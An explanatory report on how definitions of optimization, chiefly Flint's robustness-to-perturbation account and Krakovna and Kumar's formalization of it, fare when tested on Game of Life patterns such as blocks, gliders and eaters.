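# Optimization as robustness to perturbation, tested in the Game of Life and other deterministic cellular automata

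## What is the Game of Life, and which patterns matter here?

The Game of Life is a simple simulated world made up of an endless flat grid of square cells, each either on or off, and a fixed rule that switches cells on and off over time. The British mathematician John Horton Conway devised it in 1970, and Martin Gardner presented it to the public that October in his *Scientific American* column. Although it is called a game, a person only chooses which cells start on, and the rule determines everything after that. Enthusiasts have since catalogued many of the shapes that appear and have built working computers out of them.

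People who study goal-directed behaviour also use the Game of Life to test definitions of optimization. According to one family of definitions, a system optimizes when it moves from a wide range of starting configurations into a small set of target configurations, and still does so when something disturbs it. Such a definition is hard to test on a thermostat or a bacterium, because people can argue indefinitely about where the system ends and what counts as a disturbance. In the Game of Life, they can at least write down the whole world and its laws before arguing about those questions.

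### The rule

Every cell has eight neighbours, namely the cells that touch it along a side or at a corner. Time moves in steps, which enthusiasts call generations. At each step all the cells update at once, and what happens to a cell depends only on its own state and on how many of its neighbours are on. (The usual word for an on cell is "live", and for an off cell "dead".)

- An off cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are live.
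- A live cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are live.
- In every other case the cell is off in the next generation.

Let x be 1 if a cell is on now and 0 if it is off, and let n be the number of its neighbours that are on. The cell is on in the next generation if n = 3, or if n = 2 and x = 1. Enthusiasts abbreviate this rule as B3/S23, for birth with three neighbours on and survival with two or three.

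We can work out one generation by hand for a blinker, a pattern of three live cells in a row. The middle grid below shows how many live neighbours each cell in the area has.

```
generation 0    live neighbours    generation 1

.....           00000              .....
.....           12321              ..O..
.OOO.           11211              ..O..
.....           12321              ..O..
.....           00000              .....
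```

The centre cell is live and has two live neighbours, so it stays on. The two end cells have only one each, so they turn off. The off cells directly above and below the centre each have exactly three live neighbours, so they turn on. All other off cells have at most two, so they stay off. The horizontal bar has become a vertical one, and it turns back in the next generation for the same reasons.

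A *configuration* s is the complete on/off state of the grid at one moment. The configuration that follows it is its *successor*, written step(s). Applying the rule repeatedly gives the sequence s, step(s), step²(s) and so on, called the *trajectory* from s. The Game of Life is *deterministic*, meaning that every configuration has exactly one successor. Since nobody intervenes once a run has begun, two runs from the same start stay identical forever.

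The Game of Life is a cellular automaton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* characterizes such systems by a lattice of cells, a finite set of states, a local neighbourhood for each cell, and a deterministic function from the states in the neighbourhood to the cell's next state. In the Game of Life, the lattice is a square grid, the states are on and off, the neighbourhood is the cell and the eight cells around it, and the function is B3/S23. Other authors allow the function to involve chance, but the Game of Life's function is deterministic.

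The Game of Life is deterministic, but often the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. The R-pentomino, which starts with just five live cells, takes 1,103 generations to settle down. More generally, Conway's rule can support a universal computer, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out.

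### Six stock patterns

Six small patterns are enough for most of what follows. The codes for drawing the first five are in the pattern files that accompany Johnston and Greene's textbook *Conway's Game of Life* (2022), and the sixth is a standard component in larger constructions. All cells outside each drawing are off.

```
block   boat    beehive   blinker   glider   eater 1

OO      .O.     .OO.      OOO       .O.      OO..
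OO      O.O     O..O                ..O      O.O.
        OO.     .OO.                OOO      ..O.

..OO
```

The block never changes, because each of its four cells has three live neighbours and no off cell nearby has more than two. The five-cell boat and the six-cell beehive also never change. The beehive's two interior cells stay off because each has five live neighbours, too many for a birth. The blinker alternates between a horizontal and a vertical bar. The glider changes shape each generation and after four generations returns to its original form, one cell further along a diagonal. Eater 1 is a seven-cell still life that can destroy a glider arriving on a suitable path and, according to LifeWiki's *Eater 1*, recover its shape within four generations.

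A *still life* is a pattern that never changes, like the block, the boat, the beehive and an undisturbed eater. In the notation above, step(s) = s. An *oscillator* returns to its starting state in the same place after some number of generations p, its period, so that stepᵖ(s) = s; the blinker has period 2. The glider satisfies neither equation, since step⁴(s) is a shifted copy of s. Patterns that travel like this are *spaceships*, and the glider is the smallest of them. Here is its full cycle, in a fixed window of four cells by four:

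```
0       1       2       3       4

.O..    ....    ....    ....    ....
..O.    O.O.    ..O.    .O..    ..O.
OOO.    .OO.    O.O.    ..OO    ...O
....    .O..    .OO.    .OO.    .OOO
```

These patterns are all common. If one fills a region at random and lets it run, most of what is left at the end is still lifes, oscillators and spaceships, as Wolfram notes in *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century* (2025). Enthusiasts call this residue "ash". Even eater 1, which looks as if someone would have to design it, forms there on its own, and LifeWiki ranks it as the thirteenth most common still life in a large online census of ash.

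### How fast influence spreads

A cell's next state depends only on the current states of the cells in the three-by-three square centred on it. Its state two generations from now depends on a five-by-five square, because each cell in the smaller square has neighbours of its own. In general, its state t generations from now depends only on a square with sides of 2t + 1 cells.

If two configurations differ in a single cell, then after t generations they can differ only inside a square of side 2t + 1 centered on that cell. Influence therefore travels at most one cell per generation, including diagonally. Enthusiasts call this limit the speed of light and write it c. Patterns tend to move more slowly. The glider moves at c/4, or one diagonal cell every four generations, and the lightweight spaceship, which is somewhat larger, moves along a row or column at c/2.

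Suppose a glider starts a hundred cells from a block and heads straight for it along a diagonal on an otherwise empty grid. No pattern that far away could affect the block in the first 99 generations, and the glider needs about 400 to reach it. Until the two meet, one can work out the future of each as if the other did not exist.

### Different configurations can have the same successor

Each configuration has one successor, but the converse fails: a configuration may have many predecessors. The pattern files for *Conway's Game of Life* include this set of six:

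```
OO    .O    O..O    .O..    ..OO    .O.O
OO    OO    .OO.    O.OO    OO..    O.O.
```

All six are a block one generation later. The first is already a block, and the second is a block with one cell missing. In the third, the two outer cells have one live neighbour each and turn off, the two lower cells have two each and stay on, and the two off cells in the gap in the upper row have three each and turn on, which leaves a block.

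So someone who finds a lone block on the grid cannot work out which pattern came just before it. The empty grid is a more extreme case, because it has infinitely many predecessors. A live cell with no live neighbours dies in the next generation, and on its own it cannot bring another cell to life. Any number of live cells placed far enough apart will therefore leave the grid empty one generation later.

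The Game of Life is deterministic, so each configuration has only one successor. Two trajectories can merge by reaching the same configuration, but they can't split again afterward.

Some configurations have no predecessor. Mathematicians call them Gardens of Eden, and as Beer explains in *Cultivating the Garden of Eden* (2023), they can occur only as initial conditions. A counting argument that goes back to E. F. Moore in the early 1960s shows that the merging just described implies such configurations exist.

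A counting argument shows that some patterns in the Game of Life have no predecessor. Suppose a large square is divided into n × n tiles, each six cells by six. If a tile contains only a block in the middle, removing one cell of the block doesn't change the next generation, because the empty margin is wide enough to prevent interference from the surrounding tiles. Two of the 2³⁶ ways to fill a tile are therefore interchangeable, so the large square has at most (2³⁶ − 1)^(n²) fillings that could lead to different results. Each filling determines the next state of a smaller square with sides of 6n − 2 cells, since the outermost ring also depends on cells outside the large square. The smaller square has 2^((6n−2)²) possible states. For small n, the number of fillings is larger. But the effect of the interchangeable pair grows with the square's area, whereas the effect of excluding the ring grows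 only with its perimeter, so for large enough n there are more states than fillings to produce them, and some states must lack a predecessor.

"Large enough" means an n of a little over a trillion, so the argument is useless for finding a Garden of Eden. Searches have found far smaller ones, including one in the pattern files for *Conway's Game of Life* that fits in a box of twelve cells by eight.

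Different trajectories can merge in the Game of Life and many other cellular automata, but not in reversible ones, where every configuration has exactly one predecessor as well as one successor.

### Why test a definition here?

The Game of Life is attractive because its rule is short and explicit. If someone claims that a pattern always ends up in a certain state from a finite list of starting configurations, a sceptic can run them. The claim may still be hard to settle, since a run can go on for a very long time, but the laws are not in dispute and there are no hidden variables. The rule also involves no chance. In a laboratory, random noise can disturb a system, which may then drift back to its usual state. In the Game of Life, any departure from what a pattern would have done alone must come from other cells on the grid or from a person who changes the state by hand.

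The comparison between the Game of Life and physics has limits. Live cells appear and vanish without anything like conservation of matter or energy, and different trajectories can merge, which can't happen under the reversible laws that physicists usually take to be fundamental. A definition that gives strange results in the Game of Life might work better in other systems. But a definition meant to apply to physical systems in general should still give sensible results in a world this simple.

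The rule refers only to cells and their neighbours, and draws no line between an object and its surroundings. This feature causes the most trouble, and for that reason makes the test worthwhile. Blocks, gliders and eaters are names that people give to arrangements they recognize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* (2012), an earlier edition of the same entry, describes this "zoology" as being in an important sense "in the eye of the beholder". A glider, for example, is a shape that moves across the grid, not a fixed set of cells. In the cycle above, only one of the five cells that are on in generation 0 is also on in generation 4, and even that cell is off in generation 3.

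Stationary patterns raise the same difficulty. A block could be defined as its four live cells, or as a square of sixteen cells that includes the twelve off cells around them. One reason to include those twelve is that the block stays unchanged only while they are off, since a live cell in any of those positions would give some cell of the block a fourth live neighbour. The rule works the same way under either definition. But anyone who wants to ask how a block would fare elsewhere on the grid has to choose one, because the definition determines which cells to copy there and which to leave as they were.

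## What does it mean to call something an optimizing system?

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) gives a definition of the kind outlined above and calls anything that satisfies it an *optimizing system*. Such a system moves into a small set of configurations, its *target set*, from anywhere in a larger set, its *basin of attraction*. A *perturbation*, or disturbance, is a change to the state the system would otherwise have had. For example, a ball placed anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom, and a push along the way changes only its route.

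To say that a block in the Game of Life optimizes, we first have to decide which cells belong to it. Flint tries to avoid that kind of decision by looking only at whole systems, without separating the part that optimizes from the part being optimized. One of his examples of an optimizing system is a sealed chamber together with everything in it, including builders, food, beds, materials and a blueprint. If an intruder knocks down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it in the morning, and the chamber still ends up containing a house that matches the blueprint.

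For a basin B and a target set T, the definition has these parts:

- From any configuration in B, the system tends to move towards T.
- T is smaller than B.
- If something changes the configuration along the way, the system still tends to move towards the same T.

No system survives every change. If someone scrambles the atoms in the chamber thoroughly enough, no builders remain. Flint says that a system "dies" when it leaves its basin. One reviewer of the essay called the condition about changes along the way redundant, since a system that is still inside B after a change still heads for T.

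### A program that recovers from tampering

Flint's main computing example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It looks for a number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible, since this expression is never negative and is zero only when x² = 2. The program keeps an estimate of x and calculates the slope there, which is 4x(x² − 2). It then subtracts a thousandth of the slope from the estimate, and repeats these steps until the slope is almost zero. This method is called gradient descent because it uses the slope to move the estimate in the direction that lowers the expression.

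At a first guess of 1, the slope is 4 × 1 × (1 − 2) = −4, so the estimate rises by 0.004. Suppose someone pauses the program after three iterations and overwrites the estimate with 3.

```
iteration    estimate     slope       next estimate

1            1.00000      −4.00000    1.00400
2            1.00400      −3.98381    1.00798
3            1.00798      −3.96730    1.01195
             (someone overwrites the estimate with 3)
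4            3.00000      84.00000    2.91600
5            2.91600      75.85165    2.84015
6            2.84015      68.91839    2.77123
```

The estimate was approaching √2, about 1.41421, from below before the overwrite, and it approaches from above afterwards. Every later iteration differs from what it would have been, but the program still arrives at the same answer. Most programs don't behave like this. If someone overwrites a variable while a web server is using it to answer a request, the server will probably crash or send back a wrong response.

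The basin has limits, although Flint says that the first guess can be any number. A guess of −1 leads to −√2, the expression's other root, and a guess of 0 stops the program immediately because the slope there is zero. From 20, the first step overshoots to −11.84 and the estimate then settles on −√2, so overwriting the estimate with 20 would change the answer. Beyond about 22.4, each overshoot is bigger than the last and the estimate never settles. The basin includes almost every number between −22.4 and 22.4 if both roots count as targets, and is smaller if only √2 does.

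Flint also says that the disturbed and undisturbed runs give identical output, down to the last bit, if they have time to converge fully. But under his code's stopping rule, runs that approach √2 from below and from above halt about a billionth apart. When a commenter asked about the last digit, he conceded that most numerical algorithms are not quite as stable as he had claimed. Neither correction does much harm to the definition, which allows the basin to have edges and the target set to have more than one member.

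The commenter johnswentworth raised a more awkward case, a program that writes down the formula for the slope and solves algebraically for the point where it is zero. This program solves an optimization problem, but it has no running estimate that could start in a basin and move towards a target. Flint replied that practical software hardly ever works this way, and that even solvers for linear equations usually iterate. That may well be true, but it only shows that the counterexample is rare. His definition covers processes that approach their answer over time, so it will seem too narrow to anyone who thinks of optimization as finding the best value of a function by any means.

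### Balls, trees, satellites and billiards

Flint works through a series of physical examples. By his definition, the ball in the valley is an optimizing system. Its basin is every position in the valley, and its targets are the low points. It still reaches one of them if someone changes its position or speed as it rolls, but it would not if someone turned it into a cube.

Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom helps the system cope with more kinds of disturbance. For example, a barrier across the slope would stop a ball rolling by itself, but a capable robot could lift the ball over it. Flint therefore counts the system with the robot as the stronger optimizing system, and he concludes that optimization is a matter of degree. The robot also adds new weaknesses, since a single wrong bit in its memory could disable it or make it carry the ball to the highest point.

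A tree is also an optimizing system. The target set is every arrangement in which the tree has reached its full size, and the basin is every arrangement that contains a viable tree, including a seed in the ground. If someone saws off a branch, the tree keeps growing towards the target set but will reach a different member of it. It can also sprout again from a stump. In a sealed space, a tree will eventually run out of energy and decay, as anything would, so Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or judging the system only up to a fixed time.

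A satellite in orbit does not qualify. If something nudges it, it enters a slightly different orbit and has no tendency to go back. (Elsewhere in the essay Flint offers a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into, with every state of the loop in the target set. This sits badly with his verdict. An ideal orbit does not draw in the orbits next to it, so the verdict looks right and the example wrong.)

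Billiard balls rolling on a table don't count as an optimizing system either. They will come to rest somewhere, but if a hand moves one of them mid-roll, they come to rest somewhere else, and Flint sees no set of configurations that they reach despite such changes.

For both the satellite and the billiard balls, though, the answer depends on which target set one has in mind. Aryeh Englander, a commenter who works at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, relayed a colleague's point that a satellite does tend towards one end state, burnt wreckage on the ground, because drag slowly brings it down. For the billiard table, an obvious target set is all configurations in which every ball is at rest, since with friction the balls reach it from any start and after any nudge. Flint later granted that the billiard table qualifies in a sense. So his "no" means that no interesting,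 narrow target survives the disturbance, a judgment that depends partly on what counts as interesting.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Since he thinks that systems optimize to different degrees and in different ways, Flint describes them on three scales.

*Robustness* depends on how many kinds of change a system can absorb, and how large a change of each kind. A self-driving car will still reach its destination if someone moves it to another spot on the road, but probably not if someone alters the memory that holds its code. As the robot in the valley shows, adding a component can make a system more robust to some changes and less robust to others, so robustness is hard to reduce to a single number.

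*Duality* is the extent to which a system can be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. The division is clear for a robot that moves a vase. One sign of it is that the system usually recovers if someone moves the vase, whereas slight damage to the robot can stop the process entirely. A tree has no such division. Its DNA is not a separate optimizer, because every cell has its own copy and a strand of DNA does nothing without the cell around it. Johnswentworth doubted that fragility reliably identifies the part that optimizes, because a well-built machine would also survive the failure of some of its own hardware, and Flint agreed.

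*Retargetability* is how easily a tiny change can give the system a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system. Altering a few memory cells is enough to make the robot carry the vase somewhere else, but no microscopic change will make the ball roll to another part of the valley. The tree lies in between, because making it grow leaves of another shape would require editing the genes in all its cells at once. Of the three scales, retargetability comes closest to what people mean by having a goal, since the goal of a retargetable system is separable and can be swapped.

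### Improbable outcomes and the bottle cap

An older approach measures optimization by where a system ends up, without considering how it would respond to interference. In *Optimization* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that almost any random arrangement of a car's atoms would make a worse car, or no car at all. To measure how much optimization an outcome reflects, he ranks the possible outcomes by a preference ordering and counts those at least as good as the actual one. If n of the N possible outcomes are at least that good, the optimization power in bits is log₂(N/n). Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits.

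For example, a window of four rows and five columns in a Game of Life grid has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible configurations. Suppose someone prefers as few live cells as possible. If the window ends up empty, no other configuration is as good, and the measure gives 20 bits. If it ends up with one live cell, 21 configurations are at least as good (the empty one and the twenty with a single live cell), and the measure gives about 15.6 bits.

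An empty window scores 20 bits even if it was always empty. Yudkowsky recognized this sort of problem in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), where he adds that talk of optimization is justified only when no better description is available. If a coin always comes up heads, we can just say so without supposing that it wants to. He also says that talk of optimization is useful when we can perturb a system so much that we lose track of its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome. For Yudkowsky this is a point about the observer's knowledge, and a sufficiently powerful mind might have no use for the idea, whereas Flint treats optimization as a property of the system.

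The example of a bottle cap helped bring about this change. Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) criticizes definitions on which a thing optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the thing were absent or did something random. Without a cap, or with a hole in the cap, much of the water in a bottle would eventually evaporate or spill. On such a definition the cap therefore optimizes for water in the bottle, which seems absurd for a rigid piece of plastic. (Filan credits the example to Abram Demski.) He concedes that the cap does not count as an optimizer under Yudkowsky's full definition, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of it. But this makes him uneasy, because a poor optimizer whose mistakes are easy to predict from its source code should surely still count as an optimizer.

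Filan's other example is meant to rule out that escape. His liver is complicated and hard to describe. If it stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, and it is difficult to think of anything else it could do that would leave him with more money. Yet nobody would say the liver is optimizing his bank balance.

The comparison with absence can also go wrong in the other direction, as Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The name comes from a thought experiment about moral responsibility, in which a person does something by choice, but a hidden backup would have ensured the same result. If an optimizer has such a backup, the quantity it works to increase is no higher than it would be without the optimizer, so the comparison does not count it as an optimizer.

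Flint argues that the bottle and its cap are not an optimizing system because the target set is no smaller than the basin. The target set contains the configurations in which all the water molecules are inside the bottle. The basin contains exactly the same configurations, since a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. He considers the liver a necessary part of an optimizing system made up of a person trying to make money and the economy around that person. He thinks it makes no more sense to ask whether the liver is the optimizer than to ask whether a planet or its star is the one doing the orbiting. Filan replied that a liver does optimize something, such as the body's balance, and that he had only denied that it optimizes income.

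Englander's colleague objected that Flint gets the right answer about the bottle cap only because he chose to make the basin equal to the target. She would have included the water outside the bottle in the basin too. If a special cap let molecules in but never out, all the water in a sealed room would end up in the bottle, and she argued that this system ought to count as an optimizing system. It would count, and Flint accepted a similar case, a container that evaporates water poured anywhere into it and condenses it in the middle. But if the basin is defined as all the starting configurations from which the system reaches the target, then the target and the laws of motion determine what is in it, and with an ordinary cap, configurations with water outside the bottle are excluded. The objection does show that Flint should have said this, because his wording allows any set of starting points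 to be called the basin.

Filan had hoped for a definition that refers to a system's internal workings, so that one could tell whether an algorithm optimizes by inspecting it, without running it. Flint's definition instead requires knowing how the system would behave from many starting points. A commenter on Filan's post had already leaned towards this view, imagining a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms that is determined to stay on its bottle. It differs from an ordinary cap because it would stay on in a far wider range of circumstances, including hostile ones.

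### How small must the target be?

Flint states his definition three times. In two versions, the basin is "broad" and the target set is "small". In the third and most careful version, the system moves towards a target set from any configuration in a larger set. Englander's colleague noticed that these versions are not equivalent and that none specifies how large the sets should be. A target set with just one configuration fewer than the basin would satisfy the third version, though hardly anyone would call it small.

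Flint's discussion of the universe as a whole shows this gap. Everything in the universe drifts towards disorder, so one could treat the disordered configurations as a target set. Flint declines to call the universe an optimizing system because nearly all possible configurations are disordered, so the target fills almost the entire basin. He adds that it might be more accurate to call the universe an extremely weak optimizing system. The colleague thought it looked like a strong one, because it has got nearly everything into the target. Without a way to measure the two sets and a threshold for comparing them, neither Flint nor the colleague can show that the other is wrong.

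The phrase "tends to move towards" is also unclear. After three iterations the square-root program has reached about 1.012, which is closer to the target than before but still far from it. Richard Ngo argued in the comments that Flint must either require the system to reach the target set or supply a way to tell that it is getting closer. But a measure of closeness ranks all the configurations, and Ngo saw little point in also drawing a sharp line between targets and everything else. He suggested that Flint keep a *utility function*, which gives every configuration a number for how good it is, and add perturbations. Rohin Shah agreed, and proposed looking for a robust tendency for utility to increase.

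Some goals have a direction but no end point. Ngo's example is a person who wants to travel as fast as possible. Whatever speed the traveller reaches, a higher one would be better, so no set of configurations can serve as the target. Flint admitted that target sets cannot handle such goals. He also remarks in the essay that his own example of a person making money has this feature, since a bank balance has no upper limit.

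He worried that utility functions make the definition too easy to satisfy, because for any system one can invent a preference ordering under which whatever it does counts as progress. Requiring the ordering to have a short description seemed "quite dicey" to him, and he wanted the definition to pick out systems that return to their course after a push. The commenter ESRogs replied that target sets have the same weakness, because one can always include wherever a system ends up in its target set. Flint's defence is that the target set has to be small, and most systems, when pushed, go off in a new direction that a small set would not cover.

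Ngo also doubted that every system would qualify as an optimizer. In his example, a box with a rock in it sits in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock out of the box, nothing else happens. The only utility function that suits this system gives every configuration the same value, and a definition could exclude that function just as it excludes a target set that contains everything. Flint accepted the point and said he was coming to think that a version with preferences was possible. It would need a measure of how tightly the preferences constrain the system, in place of the relative size of target and basin that he used in his own version. The measure should be zero for the rock and very low for a utility function that rewards disorder, which would otherwise make every physical system an optimizer. It also could not depend on the peaks of the utility function, or the traveller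 who always wants to go faster would again fail to qualify. Flint had no such measure and asked Ngo whether he knew of one.

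## How is the definition written down for the Game of Life?

Flint states his definition in ordinary words. In October 2021 Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar published *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, which turns much of it into formulas about cells. They kept Flint's target sets instead of switching to the utility functions that Ngo had recommended. They also reintroduced a boundary between the optimizer and the rest of the world, which Flint had tried to do without, although they draw it only once, before the run starts.

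### Four analogies

Krakovna and Kumar begin by matching four of Flint's examples with patterns in the Game of Life.

| Pattern | Flint's example that it resembles | An optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Cap on a bottle | No |
| Glider | Orbiting satellite | No |
| Eater | Ball rolling in a valley | Yes |
| Mobile eater, which nobody has built | The same ball with a robot to help it | Yes |

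A block, like a bottle cap, stays where it is, but it does not appear to robustly produce any outcome beyond its own existence, and a disturbance can easily destroy it. A glider resembles the satellite because it does not return to its old path after a collision redirects it. An eater resembles the ball because it ends up in the same state, alone on the grid, from various starting configurations. The mobile eater would travel around and destroy other patterns, which would make it more robust than an ordinary eater, just as the robot makes the ball's system more robust.

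The last column records Krakovna and Kumar's intuitions. They fill it in before they introduce any formula, so it doesn't show whether the formulas lead to the same answers.

### Putting a pattern into a context

Krakovna and Kumar use "pattern" to mean any on/off state of the whole infinite grid, whereas so far in this report it has mostly meant a small arrangement of cells, such as a block. Formally, a pattern is a function that assigns true (on) or false (off) to every pair of whole-number coordinates (i, j). In this sense, a block is an infinite grid with only four live cells. A pattern is *finite* if it has finitely many live cells.

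The formalism uses three patterns. A finite pattern p represents the agent, the thing whose behaviour is in question. The *context* c represents its surroundings, and the *mask* m marks the cells that p takes over. Using patterns for all three suits a world where an agent and its surroundings consist of the same cells.

*Instantiation* combines the three into one starting configuration:

```
c_m(p)(i, j)  =  p(i, j)   if m(i, j) is true
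                 c(i, j)   otherwise
```

In words, if the mask is on at a cell, copy the cell's state from p, and if the mask is off there, copy it from c. Anyone can choose the mask freely, but Krakovna and Kumar use this one by default:

```
pad(p)(i, j) is true if p(i + x, j + y) is true
for some x and y in {−1, 0, 1}
```

When x and y are both 0, they give the cell itself, and the other eight combinations give its neighbours. The default mask therefore covers every live cell of p and a margin one cell wide around them. For a block, the mask has sixteen cells, so the twelve off cells around the block are copied along with its four live cells. With the default mask, the notation shortens to c(p).

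Here is a block placed in a context with two live cells. Each # is a cell under the mask, and all cells outside the drawings are off.

```
context c     block p       mask m        c(p)

.......       .......       .......       .......
....O..       .......       .####..       .......
.......       ..OO...       .####..       ..OO...
......O       ..OO...       .####..       ..OO..O
.......       .......       .####..       .......
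.......       .......       .......       .......
```

The upper live cell of the context lies under the mask, so instantiation replaces it with the dead cell at that position in p. The lower live cell lies outside the mask, so instantiation copies it from c and it stays on. The run starts from the grid on the right, which has five live cells.

If the mask had covered only the block's four live cells, the upper live cell would have stayed, touching a corner of the block and giving the cell there a fourth live neighbour. Under the default mask, every live cell of p starts with the same neighbours it would have on an empty grid. This protection is fairly limited, because a live context cell just outside the margin can be the third live neighbour of an off cell in the margin, which turns on in the next generation.

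Contexts that differ only under the mask produce the same starting configuration. A block's mask has sixteen cells, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 contexts produce the grid on the right.

### Why the formalism needs instantiation

The Game of Life has only one history from a given starting configuration, so watching a block sit undisturbed for a thousand generations doesn't show how it would have fared with a glider heading for it. The rule determines what follows from any other starting configuration, but it doesn't specify which other configuration counts as the same block in different surroundings. Instantiation specifies this, and Krakovna and Kumar argue that without it, questions about what an agent would do in a different context are meaningless in such a world.

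Researchers can often avoid this problem by building in the division. In reinforcement learning, for example, a fixed protocol passes observations and rewards to an agent and passes its actions back, so it is clear how to connect the same agent to a different environment. Krakovna and Kumar call such a division a *Cartesian boundary*, and they chose the Game of Life because it doesn't have one. They think the approach would also work for any deterministic system that runs in discrete steps and has an operation that, like instantiation, combines two states into a third.

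The person who picks p and m decides where an agent ends, rather than instantiation discovering it, and a different choice can give a different answer. The decision applies only to generation 0. A commenter asked whether the mask follows a glider as it moves away from its starting cells. It does not, because instantiation produces an ordinary configuration and the mask has no further use. Finding the agent again later in the run might require some kind of reverse operation, which Krakovna and Kumar have not worked out.

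The formula also guarantees that p is whole when the run begins, whatever the context, which makes some disturbances awkward to express. For example, Oscar Cunningham, another commenter, pointed out that a block recovers if someone deletes one of its cells. With the default mask, no context can represent that deletion, because instantiation always writes all four cells.

### Achieving and fixing a property

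Once instantiation has produced c(p), the rule does the rest. Krakovna and Kumar call the resulting trajectory the *computation seeded at* c(p).

A *property* P is any set of patterns, and it takes the place of Flint's target set. Since patterns are states of the whole grid, the property "a lone block at this position" has one member, while "a block somewhere on the grid" has infinitely many. A computation can reach a property in two senses:

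- It *achieves* P if stepⁿ(c(p)) is in P for at least one n.
- It *fixes* P if there is some N such that stepⁿ(c(p)) is in P for every n ≥ N.

A computation achieves a property P if it is in P at least once, and fixes P if it stays in P from some generation onwards. Any computation that fixes P also achieves it, but a computation can achieve P without fixing it. For example, a blinker alone on the grid alternates between a horizontal and a vertical bar. If P contains only the horizontal bar, the computation is in P every second generation, so it achieves P but never fixes it. If P contains both bars, the computation achieves and fixes P.

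Generation 0 counts too, so some properties are very easy to achieve. Let P be the set of all configurations that contain a block at a given position with its margin off. Instantiation puts the block there, so the computation achieves P before the rule is first applied, even if something in the context soon destroys the block. Krakovna and Kumar note that the same is true of any pattern.

The two senses agree when P is *stable*, meaning that step(q) is in P whenever q is, because a computation that enters a stable property can't leave it. Krakovna and Kumar add that any property can be made stable by including every state that follows from its members.

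But this repair can make the target much larger. A lone block is its own successor, so nothing needs adding. The horizontal blinker needs one more state. A lone glider at a given position needs infinitely many, because it keeps travelling. If P is the set of configurations that contain a block, making it stable means adding the configurations that remain after something destroys the block, and the enlarged set no longer picks out the intended outcome. Flint wants targets to be small, so anyone who repairs a property this way should check whether the larger one is still worth calling a target.

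### Robustness within a set of contexts

The central definition uses the weaker sense. Let C be a set of contexts. A pattern p is *robust for P within C* if the following holds:

```
for every c in C, there is some n such that stepⁿ(c(p)) is in P
```

For every context in C, a run that starts with the pattern in that context eventually reaches the property P. The number of generations n can differ between contexts and has no upper limit, so a pattern that reaches P in three generations in one context and a billion in another still satisfies the definition.

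Krakovna and Kumar's main example is an eater. P contains one state, the eater alone on the grid, and C contains every context made up only of gliders, in any number, moving towards the eater. They write that in these contexts the eater is eventually alone on the grid. An eater by itself never changes, so P is stable, and achieving P is equivalent to fixing it in this example.

The other example covers every oscillator and spaceship. Here C contains a single context, the empty grid, and P contains one chosen phase of the pattern's cycle, with shifted copies counting as the same. A glider, for instance, passes through four shapes, so it is robust for each of them within the empty grid.

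The differences between the contexts in C represent Flint's perturbations. One context might be empty, for example, while another contains a glider that will hit the pattern after k generations, which Krakovna and Kumar call an *embedded* perturbation.

Robustness alone is an easy condition to meet, because if p is robust for P within C, it is also robust for any larger P and within any smaller C. The definition therefore relates a pattern p to a target P and a set of contexts C, rather than classifying p as an optimizing system outright. Krakovna and Kumar say that a pattern looks more like an optimizing system as C grows and P shrinks. They leave open how to measure either size, since they found several candidates but none that was clearly right.

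### A basin that consists of contexts

In dynamical systems, a basin of attraction is a set of states of the whole system. The Santa Fe Institute's *basin of attraction* entry in its online glossary describes it as all the values of the system's variables that lead the system towards a given *attractor*, a state or cycle of states into which it settles. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, gives an example from rule 4, a cellular automaton on a single row. Under rule 4, a cell is on in the next generation only if it is on now and both of its neighbours are off. These three rows therefore all end up as the first one:

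```
.O......      .O.OO...      .O..OOO.
```

The first row is an attractor, and all three belong to its basin.

Krakovna and Kumar use "basin of attraction" differently. For a pattern p and a property P, it is the largest set of contexts B such that p is robust for P within B. There is always exactly one such set, because one can check each context separately. A context c belongs to B if the computation seeded at c(p) achieves P.

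Let p be a block, and let P contain only that block, alone on the grid. The empty grid belongs to the basin in Krakovna and Kumar's sense, because putting a block into it immediately gives a lone block, but it does not belong to the basin in the usual sense, because an empty grid stays empty. A grid containing only three cells of a block belongs to the usual basin, because it becomes a lone block one generation later. But with the default mask, no context c gives this grid as the starting configuration, because every c(p) already contains the complete block.

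A basin in the usual sense is also defined by an attractor, but Krakovna and Kumar's P can be any set of states, including one that the computation passes through only once.

Let U be the set of all configurations from which the grid eventually reaches P. Then c is in B exactly when c(p) is in U. If p is the empty pattern, its default mask has no cells, so instantiating it leaves the context unchanged, and B and U are the same set.

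If P contains only the empty grid, the basin of the empty pattern consists of all configurations that eventually die out. The earlier result about patterns that die out therefore implies that no algorithm can decide for every finite context whether it belongs to this basin.

The change from states to contexts affects Flint's requirement that the target be smaller than the basin. In his version, both are sets of configurations that the system can occupy. Here, B contains contexts, while P contains states of the grid with the pattern already in it. Anyone comparing their sizes should probably first replace each context c with the starting configuration c(p). Otherwise, on any finite region that contains the block's mask, they will count each starting configuration 65,536 times.

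### The smallest target that fits

One can also fix the pattern p and the contexts C and look for a target. The *minimal property* of p within C is the smallest P such that p is robust for P within C. Krakovna and Kumar link it to a system's *behavioural objective*, the goal the system appears to pursue, judging by what it does in some set of situations. Every property for which p is robust within C is a possible behavioural objective, and the minimal ones are candidates for the simplest.

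For now, a property's size is the number of its members. For the eater with approaching gliders, the minimal property has one member, the grid with only the eater. No other single state would work, because C includes the context with no gliders, and in that context the grid never contains anything but the eater.

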